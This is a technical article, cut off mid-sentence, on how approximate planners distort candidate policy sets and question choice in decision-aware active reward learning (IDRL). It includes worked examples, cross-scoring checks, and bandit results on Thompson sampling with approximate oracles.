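# Planner error and candidate policy sets in decision-aware reward queries

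## How choosing a reward question depends on a planner

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number attached to each situation the program can be in. Textbook problems come with these numbers, but in practice a person has to supply them. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain that this is hard because people struggle to turn a preference into a precise quantity, and a full specification needs one for every state and action. Reward learning instead infers the reward function from a person's demonstrations, ratings or comparisons. In active reward learning, the program also chooses what to ask.

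Asking wherever the reward is most uncertain wastes questions whenever the uncertain rewards don't affect which action is best. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a small example in which the learner knows that one action in a state leads to a lower return than another. The learner can already pick the better action, but if it were trying to measure rewards accurately, it might have reason to keep asking about both.

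*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) introduces IDRL, a method based on this observation. In its opening example, a robot has four moves to collect food for a person whose tastes it does not know. Only two routes are worth considering. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice between them depends on the apple and the corn. The robot needs to ask only two questions, while a learner that asked about every food would need four.

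Finding out that only two routes are worth considering requires computing the best route for each taste the person might have. A planner does this computation. It can be any procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy meant to be optimal for it. IDRL runs its planner repeatedly, on guesses about the reward, to decide what to ask, so bad planning can lead to poor questions before anyone acts on the answers.

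### Policies, returns and beliefs

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting step by step under chance, which consists of states, actions, and probabilities for where each action leads from each state. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in every state, or a probability for each action. Lindner and colleagues assume that the learner can easily try out policies, for instance in a simulator. Answers to reward questions are harder to get, because a person has to judge a state or a stretch of behaviour.

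Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step, and the return of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. It helps to do this sum state by state. For each state, add up the visits the policy is expected to make, with a visit at step t counting γ^t. The resulting list of numbers is the policy's visitation vector, f. With γ = 0.9, a policy that is certain to be in some state at step 0 and at step 2, and never again, has 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 in that entry. If r is the vector of rewards, one per state, the return is the inner product

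G(π) = f · r.

The visitation vector depends only on the policy and the environment, so the learner can estimate it by running the policy in simulation. The learner needs to ask the person questions only to learn about r.

Regret is the return of the optimal policy under the true reward minus the return of the policy actually delivered. Lindner and colleagues measure it for the policy the learner delivers after the last question, so a poor guess partway through does not itself add to regret. Regan and Boutilier use the same difference in returns but guard against the worst reward function still possible, whereas IDRL assigns probabilities to reward functions.

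Those probabilities form the reward posterior, the learner's distribution over reward functions given the answers so far. The learner updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer. Because the return is linear in r, the posterior also gives a distribution over the return of any policy whose visitation vector is known, and over the difference in return between two such policies, which IDRL uses.

### One round of questioning

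Ideally the learner would ask whatever tells it most about which policy is optimal. Lindner and colleagues give two reasons against using that target directly. It requires a probability for every possible policy, which is intractable in general. It also gives a toss-up between two nearly equal policies the same weight as a choice between a good policy and a terrible one. So they work with a short list of policies, the candidate set, and with differences in return. The procedure is this:

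1. Draw a reward function at random from the posterior, run the planner on it as if it were true, and keep the policy that comes out. Do this N times. The policies kept are the candidate set.
2. Among all pairs of candidates, take the pair whose difference in return has the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is: (π₁, π₂) = argmax H(G(π) − G(π′) | D), where D stands for the answers so far.
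3. From the query pool, meaning the questions available this round, ask the one with the highest information gain about that difference: q* = argmax I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q | D). Information gain is the expected fall in entropy.
4. Update the reward posterior with the answer.
5. Optionally refresh the candidate set by repeating step 1 with the new posterior, then return to step 2.
6. When the questions run out, plan once more, this time on the posterior mean of the reward, and deliver that policy.

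Step 1 is Thompson sampling, a 1933 technique better known as a way of choosing actions. Here it collects plausibly optimal policies, those that are best under some reward function that is still plausible under the posterior. If the planner is exact, each draw produces a given policy with its posterior probability of being optimal (ties aside). In the version of IDRL that computes its equations exactly, Lindner and colleagues use five candidates and draw new ones after every answer, unless they note otherwise.

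That exact version uses a Gaussian process as its reward model, so the rewards of any group of states have a joint normal distribution. Steps 2 and 3 then reduce to arithmetic. If μ is the mean of the rewards, Σ is their covariance matrix, and v is the difference between the two visitation vectors, then the difference in return is normal with mean v'μ and variance v'Σv. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its variance and increases with it, so step 2 picks the pair with the largest v'Σv.

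For step 3, suppose a question asks for a weighted sum of rewards, with weights c, and the answer carries noise of variance σ². After the answer, the variance of the difference is

v'Σv − (v'Σc)² / (c'Σc + σ²).

This expression does not include the person's actual answer, so the learner can rank every question in the pool before asking any of them. Both routes collect the cherry, so its entry in v is zero, and a question about it removes no variance unless the posterior correlates the cherry's reward with the apple's or the corn's. Such correlations can be useful. In one of the gridworlds that Lindner and colleagues tested, the model gives all objects of one type the same reward, so a single answer applies to all of them.

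### Three items

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows the mechanism. Each policy collects one of three items, A, B or C, so its return is the reward of that item. The learner's beliefs about the rewards are independent and normal: A has mean 1.0 and variance 1, B has mean 0.8 and variance 1, and C has mean −3.0 and variance 4. Each question is about the reward of one item, and the answer has noise of variance 1.

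C is the best item in only about one in fifty sampled reward functions, so a handful of correctly planned samples will usually give the candidate set {A, B}. The only pair is then A and B, so v is (1, −1, 0) and the difference between A and B has variance 1 + 1 = 2. A question about either A or B halves that item's variance from 1 to 0.5, which reduces the variance of the difference to 1.5. A question about C leaves it at 2.

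| Question | Variance removed from the item's own reward | Variance of A − B after the answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| C | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.008 |

A learner designed to reduce its overall uncertainty about rewards would ask about C, since that answer removes more than six times as much variance as an answer about A or B. IDRL asks about A or B instead.

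Other kinds of question fit the same formula. If the person reports how much better A is than B, again with noise of variance 1, then c equals v and the variance falls from 2 to about 0.67. People more often name the one they prefer. In the exact version, Lindner and colleagues approximate these yes-or-no answers as noisy reports of the difference.

### The value of a question

The last column of the table needs a definition. Reducing variance is only a means to an end, the end being a better choice. The value of a question is the expected rise in the return of the best choice:

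value(q) = E[ max over π of the mean return of π after the answer ] − max over π of the mean return of π now.

Decision analysts call this the expected value of information, and *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines it this way for a system that recommends items to a user. In Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the maximum of a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate, the same quantity is called the knowledge gradient, as in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018).

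For the three items it has a closed form. An answer about A will move A's mean up or down by an amount the learner cannot foresee, but whose standard deviation it can compute: s = √0.5, about 0.71. The answer pays off only if it changes the choice, which here means dragging A's mean down past B's, a gap of g = 0.2. Averaging over all answers gives

value = s·φ(g/s) − g·Φ(−g/s),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This comes to 0.19. B has the same gap to cross in the other direction and the same s, hence the same value. An answer about C moves C's mean much further, with s about 1.79, but C has to climb 4.0 to overtake A. Its value is 0.008.

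The value of a direct comparison was harder to compute, because the distribution is no longer normal after learning which of two items a person prefers. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) gives an exact formula for when the beliefs before the question are normal and the person's choice follows a probit model, meaning that the person compares the two rewards with some normal noise added to the difference. For a comparison of A and B with noise of variance 1, the formula gives a value of about 0.37, nearly double that of a question about either item alone.

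Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin (2012), in *Active Collaborative Filtering*, tested the idea on film ratings. Their program could ask a user to rate one more film before recommending another. Its recommendations improved significantly more when it chose the film by the value of the question than when it chose at random. Choosing the film whose ratings had the greatest entropy gave practically the same results as choosing at random. They also note that the definition looks only one question ahead. A pair of questions can be decisive even when neither has any value alone, and a learner that values questions one at a time will never find such a pair.

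*Efficient computation of the Knowledge Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (2022) notes that a question can never have negative value under this definition. This is because the maximum is a convex function. But the argument assumes that the learner finds the best choice after each answer. A learner with an unreliable planner may not find it, and can end up with a worse policy even after a good answer.

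IDRL chooses questions by variance rather than by computing this value. In the example, A and B are equally good questions and C is a poor one by either criterion, but the two criteria can give different results. Suppose A's mean were 5.0 instead of 1.0. The variance of A − B would still be 2, and a question about A would still reduce it to 1.5. With {A, B} as candidates, IDRL would therefore ask the same question as before, although its value would now be practically zero. Step 1 guards against this because B would beat A in fewer than two sampled reward functions per thousand, so B would almost never become a candidate. In the Gaussian case, then, the means influence the choice of question only through the candidate set (and through the query pool, if the learner builds the pool from its current policies), so the choice depends heavily on a list of five policies.

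### From the answers to the final policy

Step 6 uses the mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected loss relative to the true optimum. The proof relies mainly on linearity. The expected return of a fixed policy is f · E[r], so whichever policy maximises return under the mean reward also maximises expected return. In the example, a learner that had to stop now would deliver A, with an expected regret of just under 0.5. One question about A lowers that regret by 0.19 on average, because the value of a question is also the expected fall in regret.

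Someone who cares more about avoiding a bad outcome than getting a good one may want a different last step. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) treats planning on the mean as the risk-neutral option and offers a policy that balances expected return against conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst cases.

The candidate set determines which questions the learner asks, but it does not restrict the final plan. The planner searches all policies again, so if C's mean rose above the others, the learner would deliver C even though C had never been a candidate. This gives only limited protection against a bad candidate set, because with independent beliefs C's mean cannot change until the learner asks about C, and it won't ask while the candidates are {A, B}. Lindner and colleagues make one exception, in a simulated driving task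 with a noisy planner, where the candidates also serve as a lookup table. Whenever a stored policy beats the planner's own result for the current reward function, the stored policy replaces it.

The procedure has three weak points and can require many planner runs. First, planner error, the return lost by using the planner's policy instead of the optimal one, can put a spurious candidate on the list, meaning a policy that is there only because planning failed. The learner then uses questions to distinguish it from the other candidates. Second, the list may omit the policy that is best under the true reward, and the learner may then never ask the questions that would reveal it. Third, the list may suffer premature collapse, shrinking to one policy or near-copies of one while a better policy is still plausible, which leaves no difference worth asking about. Each full refresh of the list takes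 one planner run per candidate, so redrawing five candidates after each of twenty answers takes a hundred runs before the final plan.

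## Choosing a planner and checking its output

An exact planner returns the best policy for any reward function it is given. Most planners are not exact, and it's impossible to tell from the policy alone how far it is from the best one. A learner that bases its questions on sampled plans therefore needs a planner that suits the problem and a way to check the plans before it asks those questions.

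### The planners in IDRL

Lindner and colleagues used different planners in different environments. In their smallest environments, they solved each sampled reward function exactly, either by linear programming or by scoring every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state). Scoring every policy is feasible when few policies differ in effect. In the Junction environment, a track that forks once, only the action at the fork matters, so there are two policies to score. Their 10 × 10 gridworld has five actions in each of 100 states, which gives 5^100 deterministic policies (about 10^70), too many to score.

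Linear programming avoids the table by treating visits as the unknowns. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The program is

maximise Σ r(s)·x(s, a), subject to Σₐ x(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·x(s, a) for every s′, and x ≥ 0,

where p₀ is the probability of starting in a state and P gives the transition probabilities. The constraint makes the visits to each state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. For the gridworld this means 500 unknowns and 100 equations, which is easy for a modern solver. Adding up x over actions gives the exact visitation vector, so the learner doesn't need to simulate anything. The method does require known transition probabilities and a list of states short enough to write down.

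The driving task has continuous positions and speeds, which rules out such a list. A policy consists of five pairs of steering and acceleration inputs, each held for ten steps, so the planner has only ten numbers to choose. Lindner and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose optimiser that follows the slope of the return upward while keeping each number within bounds. It suits smooth problems with few variables, but it stops at a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. The other car follows a fixed path and the motion has no randomness, so one simulated drive is enough to evaluate a policy exactly.

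In the corridor tasks, a simulated robot (a swimmer or a four-legged "ant") moves along 13 cells and has to stop at a goal. The planner is augmented random search, which Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) present in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. The policy is a matrix of weights that turns the robot's readings into motor commands. At each update, the search shifts the weights forwards and backwards along several random directions and runs every shifted policy. It then moves the weights towards the shifts that produced more reward. It needs no model of the robot and no neural network, and it suits tasks where a simple policy does well.

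For standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, such as running and hopping, Lindner and colleagues used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a deep reinforcement learning method. SAC trains one neural network to choose actions and others to predict returns. It can handle problems too large for the other planners, but gives weaker assurance about the result. This version of IDRL keeps three candidate policies instead of five and estimates their visitation vectors from simulated runs.

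Sometimes changing the problem makes it possible to use an exact planner. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) tested a mobile robot that could move only along a lattice of permitted motions. Their planner could always find the optimal path on the lattice in polynomial time.

### Four kinds of error

A planner can miss the global optimum. L-BFGS-B can converge to a worse local optimum, and deep reinforcement learning can fall short when training ends too early. IDRL with SAC trains each candidate for ten million steps over 100 updates, so a candidate gets 100,000 steps on each newly drawn reward function. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC for a million steps on comparable tasks. But IDRL's candidates start from their previous weights, which helps if the new reward function resembles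 the old one.

More training would fix only some failed runs. Among the failed runs of augmented random search, Mania and colleagues distinguished those that would have reached a high return with more updates from those that had settled into a locally optimal behaviour. The exact stopping point can also matter, because a run can produce a good policy and still end on a bad one. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports the standard deviation of the return over the last 20 saved versions of each training run. For deep Q-networks, which learn a value for each action, the median was between 5.1 and 21.0 points, depending on the variant and task. For the paper's own method, it was at most 0.6.

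Other errors are systematic. SAC maximises return plus a bonus for entropy, or unpredictability in its actions. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that this bonus can lead SAC away from the best policy when a task requires precise actions at a series of critical moments. On a simulated quadrotor, SAC learned well under simplified physics but always failed under a realistic model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common deep method, could succeed from the same starting conditions.

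The form of the policy can have a similar effect. The swimmer's policy in the corridor is linear in the robot's readings and an on-off indicator for each cell, so it can add a different constant push in each cell but must respond to its joints in the same way everywhere. A systematic preference can also come from the combination of planner and reward. Several MuJoCo tasks give a bonus for every step without a fall, and augmented random search found policies that collect it by standing still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues solved this by subtracting the bonus during training. That is harder in reward learning, because the part of a sampled reward function that acts as a bonus isn't labeled.

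Results also depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Tanaka and Mahmood ran PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 robot-control tasks, changing only the seed. Only about 32% of the resulting sets of returns were compatible with a normal distribution, and others were lopsided or had two peaks. On the pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO runs failed, and their returns fell outside one standard deviation of the mean. Augmented random search was similarly unreliable. Over 100 seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most of its six tasks, but only 20% of the time on the two-legged walker.

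These failure rates are a serious problem for a list of candidates. If each planner run fails independently with probability 0.3, a list of three contains at least one failure 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a list of five 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

Some planners produce more consistent returns across runs than others. Tanaka and Mahmood measured the spread as the width of the middle 90% of runs, as a share of the range of possible returns. Over the last 100,000 steps of training, it averaged 33% for PPO and 25% for SAC on 21 tasks where every method made some progress. It averaged 17% for TD-MPC2 and 11% for TD-MPC, which both learn a model of the environment and plan with it. This is a reason to consider such methods for producing candidate policies, though the experiments used one fixed reward function per task, not samples from a posterior.

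Seed variation is especially harmful here because the learner attributes a difference between two candidates to a difference between two rewards. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward objectives with three seeds each and found more variation between runs than between objectives. Three seeds are few, but IDRL uses only one run per sampled reward. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), by contrast, repeated reinforcement learning of language models on programming problems with three seeds and found less disruptive variation. The smaller models' success rates had standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points, and the training variants kept their order on every seed. The larger models varied even less. These results suggest measuring the spread for the planner and task at hand, since a figure from another domain could be too high or too low.

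Finally, the learner can have a good policy and measure it badly. Outside small or deterministic problems, it estimates a visitation vector by averaging over rollouts, meaning simulated runs of the policy. Let v̂ be the estimated difference between two visitation vectors, and K the covariance of its error. If the estimate is correct on average, then

E[v̂'Σv̂] = v'Σv + tr(ΣK),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The extra term is never negative. Noisy rollouts therefore inflate the variance that IDRL uses to choose a pair, and picking the largest variance favours pairs with noisy estimates.

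Suppose two candidates in the three-item problem from the previous section are the same policy, which collects A half the time and B the other half. Their true difference in return is zero, but the estimated variance of that difference averages 0.1 with ten rollouts each and 0.01 with a hundred. These values are small compared with the initial variance of 2 between A and B, but they could matter later, when answers have reduced the real uncertainty.

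Extra rollouts reduce evaluation noise, but they won't improve a badly trained policy. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates this noise from variation between training seeds, and points out that the noise calls for more evaluations and the variation for more seeds.

### What one failed plan does to the questions

In the three-item problem, C has by far the lowest mean reward and the largest variance. An exact planner usually leaves C off the list, so the learner asks about A or B. Suppose that one planner run receives a sampled reward function under which A is best, but mistakenly returns the policy that collects C. The list becomes {A, B, C}, with C as a spurious candidate.

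| Pair | Mean difference in return | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 2 |
| A and C | 4.0 | 5 |
| B and C | 3.8 | 5 |

IDRL selects a pair with the largest variance, say A and C. A question about C would reduce that variance from 5 to 1.8, while a question about A would reduce it only to 4.5. So the learner asks about C, a question worth about 0.008, instead of one worth 0.19.

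This happens because the rule for choosing a pair ignores the means. A's mean is 4.0 higher than C's, or about 1.8 standard deviations, and C beats A with a probability of only about 0.04. Choosing by large variance makes sense only among policies that all have a real chance of being best. The learner relies on the planner to exclude the others, and the selection rule does not remove any that a failed planner run lets through.

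How much this slows learning depends on how long C stays on the list. After one answer, C's variance falls from 4 to 0.8, and A and B again form the pair with the largest variance. But if C remains, the learner will ask about it again. None of these variances depend on the person's answers, so the order of questions is fixed in advance: C, A, B, C, A, B, if ties between A and B go to A. After six questions, the variance of A − B is 0.67, compared with 0.5 if only A and B were on the list.

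An exact planner would also put C on a list of five about 9% of the time, because C is occasionally optimal under a sampled reward. The learner would then ask the same poor question. With an unreliable planner, the learner can waste questions this way regularly.

### Cross-scoring and the lookup table

A cheap check follows from the formula G = f · r. Once the learner has a visitation vector for each candidate, it can compute the return of every candidate under every sampled reward function, without planning again. Let rᵢ be the reward function that the planner received when it produced candidate i. If the planner worked, no other candidate should score higher than i under rᵢ. If candidate j does score higher, the planner's error on rᵢ is at least

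fⱼ · rᵢ − fᵢ · rᵢ,

and j should take i's place on the list.

Suppose the learner drew three reward functions for A, B and C. The planner returned the policy that collects A for r₁, the one that collects B for r₂, and the one that collects C for r₃.

| Sampled rewards (A, B, C) | Score of candidate 1 (A) | Score of candidate 2 (B) | Score of candidate 3 (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ = (1.4, 0.3, −2.5) | 1.4 | 0.3 | −2.5 |
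| r₂ = (0.2, 1.5, −4.1) | 0.2 | 1.5 | −4.1 |
| r₃ = (1.9, 0.6, −1.2) | 1.9 | 0.6 | −1.2 |

The first two plans pass the check. Under r₃, candidate 1 scores 1.9 and candidate 3 scores −1.2, so the planner's error is at least 3.1. Candidate 1 replaces candidate 3, the list no longer includes C, and the learner goes back to asking about A or B.

This repair comes from the driving task. Wilde and colleagues proposed asking about pairs of paths for which a wrong choice would lose the most reward, and computing that loss requires optimal paths. Their optimiser, L-BFGS, could return suboptimal paths, so they compared each result with a table of paths sampled in advance and used the best path. Lindner and colleagues adopted this repair, using the candidate set as the table.

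They also tested Wilde and colleagues' method as a baseline, measuring one candidate's regret under another's reward function as a difference in returns. This is the subtraction in the check above with the sign reversed. With an exact planner and exact visitation vectors, this regret can't be negative, so any program that computes it can report planner errors from negative values without extra computation.

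The learner should make all the comparisons against the original list before replacing anything. A policy that fails under its own reward function may be the best one available under another, so replacing policies one at a time could delete it too early.

When visitation vectors are estimated, one policy's small lead over another may be due to noise. Scoring a policy on the same rollouts that selected it is also likely to overestimate its performance. Mania and colleagues kept their evaluation runs out of training and averaged each reported return over 100 rollouts. Comparing two policies under the same random events also reduces noise. *Direct Random Search for Fine Tuning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) did this by giving both policies in each pair the same environment seed, so luck that affects both equally cancels when the learner subtracts their returns.

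The check also applies to the SAC version of IDRL. Its reward model is a neural network with a linear last layer, so discounted sums of that layer's input features can replace state visits.

### Running the checks

Cross-scoring fits into a longer routine, which a learner can run whenever it builds a new list:

1. Plan for each sampled reward function, saving a few late versions of the policy from each training run. Estimate a visitation vector for every saved policy from fresh rollouts.
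2. Score every saved policy under every sampled reward function. For each one, keep the best policy and record how far it beat the planner's own result, ignoring leads that rollout noise could explain.
3. Draw many more reward functions from the posterior, say a thousand, and count how often each candidate is best.
4. Rerun the planner on some of the sampled reward functions with new seeds, and record how much the returns vary.
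5. Compare the planner errors found so far with the differences in return between the leading candidates.
6. Before delivering the final policy, score it against the stored policies under the posterior mean of the reward.

Counting how often each policy wins shows what the variance rule leaves out. The count requires only inner products, so a thousand draws add no planning. In the three-item problem, C would be best in about 2% of draws. The count can undervalue a policy that wins rarely but by a wide margin, so it helps to also record each policy's average lead over the current favourite, counting a loss as zero. B's average lead over A is 0.47, and C's is 0.03. The learner could therefore leave C out when it chooses a pair, but keep it in the table in case later answers improve its prospects.

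Repeated runs need different seeds, because repeating a failed run with its old seed may only reproduce the failure. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a system for training robots in the Gazebo simulator, reports that five runs with the same seed produced identical policies, while five runs with different seeds varied by about 7% in final return.

If each run has an independent 30% chance of failing, the best of three runs fails 2.7% of the time. A list of five candidates chosen this way takes 15 runs to build and still contains at least one failure about 13% of the time. Augmented random search fails 80% of the time on the two-legged walker, so each candidate would need 11 runs to bring its risk of failure below 10%. At that failure rate, switching planners is probably better than adding runs.

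The relevant statistic for choosing between planners is the average over seeds, not the best run. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval for that average shrank from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. Two or three seeds are therefore too few to distinguish planners of similar quality.

How much a planner error matters depends on the differences in return between policies. In the three-item problem, a planner that can lose up to 0.1 could confuse A and B only when their sampled rewards lie within 0.1 of each other, which happens in about 6% of draws. A planner that can lose up to 1 could confuse them in about half of all draws, so its list would be weak evidence of which one the sampled rewards favour. Yet that planner could return C in only about 5% of draws, compared with 2% for an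 exact planner. Moderate errors mainly confuse good policies with each other. Outright failures, like the 30% of PPO runs on the pendulum, are more likely to add a policy such as C to the list.

The final plan is worth extra planner runs because an error there adds directly to the regret, and the learner can't ask more questions to correct it. Planner error can also affect measured regret. When Lindner and colleagues didn't know the optimal policy, they substituted one trained on the true reward function. If that policy is suboptimal, the measured regret is too low.

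### What cross-scoring misses

Cross-scoring finds an error only when another candidate scores higher under the same reward. If the learner had drawn only r₂ and r₃, its list would have been {B, C}. Under r₃, the best alternative would have been B, with a score of 0.6, so the check would have reported an error of 1.8 instead of the true 3.1. If every run had returned C, the check would have reported no error.

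The check works best when many reward functions share the same optimal policy, because one successful run can then reveal the failures of the others. If four samples share an optimum and each run has a 30% chance of failing, all four fail less than 1% of the time. Wilde and colleagues found some evidence of this structure when they drew 3,000 random sets of weights in the driving task. The errors of the resulting paths clustered around a few values, even though the actions were continuous. Their mobile robot had between 5 and 32 sampled paths, depending on the start and goal. When every reward function has its own optimum, the other candidates are only rough substitutes, and the check will miss small errors.

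A systematic preference is harder to detect. If SAC fails on the quadrotor with every seed, all the candidates are failures, and running more seeds only adds more failures. Adding a policy from another source, such as PPO or a hand-written controller, can reveal the fault. It can go into the lookup table like any other policy, and a single high score is enough. But the comparison will still miss any good policy that none of the sources produces.

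When the transition probabilities are known, there is also a check that doesn't depend on the other candidates. Take any function V over states that satisfies

V(s) ≥ r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)

for every state s and action a. Its average over the starting states, Σ p₀(s)·V(s), is an upper limit on the return of every policy. The gap between this limit and a candidate's score is the most that the planner can have lost. Deep reinforcement learning methods also produce estimates of V, but training doesn't ensure that they satisfy the inequality everywhere, so they provide no such limit.

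## When an approximate planner prevents learning

The checks in the previous section catch only some planner errors. For some planners, the remaining errors matter less as more answers come in, because each answer narrows the posterior and brings the sampled rewards closer to the true ones. For others, the errors prevent the observations that would correct them, so further data doesn't help.

The clearest evidence comes from the theory of multi-armed bandits. A bandit learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown mean. Thompson sampling draws a mean for every arm from the posterior and plays the arm with the highest draw. In the combinatorial version, the learner plays a set of arms at once, such as the edges of a route, and finding the best set for a given draw can itself be hard. Bandit papers call the program that solves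 this problem an oracle. Like a planner, it takes values as input and returns a choice.

A bandit learner's regret is the sum of its losses over all T rounds. The average loss per round approaches zero if regret grows more slowly than T, for example like log T, but not if it grows in proportion to T.

### An arm that the learner never tries

Wang and Chen (2018), in *Thompson Sampling for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, prove that Thompson sampling with an exact oracle has regret of order log T. They then consider an oracle that guarantees only a fraction λ of the optimum: for whatever means it receives, it returns an arm worth at least λ times the best one. Holding a learner with such an oracle to the true optimum would be unfair, so they use a weaker standard, approximation regret:

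Σₜ (λ · max μᵢ − μ₍ₜ₎),

where μᵢ is the true mean of arm i and μ₍ₜ₎ is the true mean of the arm played in round t. Their theorem is that there are a bandit and an oracle of this kind for which even approximation regret grows in proportion to T.

The bandit has three arms with means 0.9, 0.82 and 0.7, and λ is 0.8, so the learner needs an average reward of only 0.72 per round. Arm 2 exceeds that target by 0.10 and arm 3 misses it by 0.02. Given a sampled mean for each arm, the oracle sets a threshold at 0.8 times the highest sampled mean. It returns arm 3 if arm 3's sampled mean meets the threshold, otherwise arm 2 if arm 2's does, and otherwise arm 1. The arm it returns always satisfies the guarantee.

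Suppose the learner has played arms 2 and 3 very often and arm 1 never. The draws for arms 2 and 3 are then close to 0.82 and 0.7, while the draw for arm 1 is still equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Arm 1 can't be the oracle's choice, because even a draw of 1 only puts the bar at 0.8, which arm 2 clears. But arm 1's draw does affect whether arm 3 clears the bar, which happens whenever the draw is below 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The learner therefore plays arm 3 in 87.5% of rounds and arm 2 in the rest, and its approximation regret per round is

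0.875 × 0.02 − 0.125 × 0.10 = 0.005.

Wang and Chen allow for small errors in the draws and prove a lower bound of 0.0035. The loss relative to the best arm is 0.185 per round. The learner never observes arm 1, so its belief about arm 1 never changes and the loss continues indefinitely.

A learner needs some bad luck to reach this state, because the oracle sometimes returns arm 1 when beliefs are fresh. The proof assumes that the learner plays only arms 2 and 3 for the first 20 million rounds. This needs to have only some fixed positive probability, however small, so the theorem gives little information about how often a learner would get stuck.

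Learning fails because the oracle's choice depends on the mean of arm 1 but never produces an observation of arm 1. The oracle's inaccuracy is not the cause, since given the true means it would return arm 2, which easily meets the target.

Optimism would avoid the problem. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods score each arm by the top of a plausible range instead of by a random draw. An arm that the learner has never played would score at least 1, which would put the bar at 0.8 or higher and rule out arm 3. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *The Hardness Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Greedy Oracle*, explain the general reason. Write μ̄ for the optimistic scores, S* for the best choice and Sₜ for the one played, with r(S, μ) the expected reward of S. Then

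λ·r(S*, μ) ≤ λ·r(S*, μ̄) ≤ r(Sₜ, μ̄).

The first step holds because, with high probability, the scores are at least as high as the true means. The second is the oracle's guarantee. The learner can therefore miss its target by at most the amount it overestimates the choice it has just played, and playing that choice corrects the overestimate. Thompson sampling uses random draws as scores, and these can fall below the true means, so the first step fails. Repairing the argument would require the learner to have played S* often, which an approximate oracle may prevent.

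### Oracles that people actually use

Kong and colleagues call the three-arm oracle artificial, which seems fair. Perrault (2023), in *When Combinatorial Thompson Sampling meets Approximation Regret*, adds that the problem doesn't need an approximation, since a program could simply compare the three arms. Both ask whether Thompson sampling also fails with more ordinary oracles.

Wen, Kveton and Ashkan (2014), in *Efficient Learning in Large-Scale Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, prove that regret grows more slowly than T with any fixed oracle. They measure regret against the oracle's own answer under the true values and average it over the prior. Given the data so far, the sampled values and the true values have the same distribution, so the oracle's answers to them do too.

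But this guarantee can hold while the learner learns nothing. In the stuck learner example, suppose arm 1's true mean is uniform between 0 and 1. If that mean is above 0.875, the oracle would choose arm 2, worth 0.82. The learner averages 0.715, so it loses 0.105 per round. If the mean is below 0.875, the oracle would choose arm 3, worth 0.7, and the learner beats it by 0.015. The learner's average regret by this measure is 0.125 × 0.105 − 0.875 × 0.015 = 0, although it never finds out anything about arm 1. Wang and Chen note that their theorem doesn't contradict the earlier one, because they fix the true means instead of averaging over them.

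Kong and colleagues study the greedy oracle, which builds a set by repeatedly adding the item that raises the expected reward most. In their main example, an advertiser chooses two of four web pages to reach as many users as possible. Page 2 is the best single page, so the greedy oracle takes it first and then adds page 1, which gives an expected 0.892 users. The best pair, pages 1 and 4, reaches an expected 0.97. Kong and colleagues measure regret against the greedy answer of 0.892 and show that Thompson sampling learns to match it.

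It may learn slowly, though. Page 2 alone reaches 0.5 users and page 3 alone reaches 0.5 − Δ, where Δ is a small gap. The oracle picks page 3 first whenever the draws put it ahead, and telling the two pages apart takes on the order of log T/Δ² plays of page 3. In an ordinary bandit, each such mistake loses only Δ, so the total loss is of order log T/Δ. Here, every pair containing page 3 loses at least 0.008 + 0.52Δ, because starting with the wrong page also leads to a worse second choice. If Δ is 0.001, each mistake loses at least 0.0085, more than eight times Δ. The total loss is therefore of order log T/Δ², and Kong and colleagues prove a nearly matching upper bound for the greedy oracle in general.

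This oracle permits learning, unlike the three-arm oracle, because it takes the option with the highest draw at each step. If the learner knows little about the page that greedy ought to take, that page's draws vary widely. Some will be high enough for the oracle to choose the page, and the learner then observes it. In the three-arm problem, no draw of arm 1 can make the oracle choose that arm.

Learning in this sense does not remove the greedy oracle's own error. A learner that matches the greedy answer still loses 0.078 per round against the best pair, however much data it has.

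### Perrault's condition

Perrault restores the faster rate, log T/Δ, for oracles that meet a condition he calls REDUCE2EXACT. The oracle must work in two stages. It first solves one or more sub-problems exactly, and then assembles their solutions into a final choice. The shortfall of that choice must satisfy

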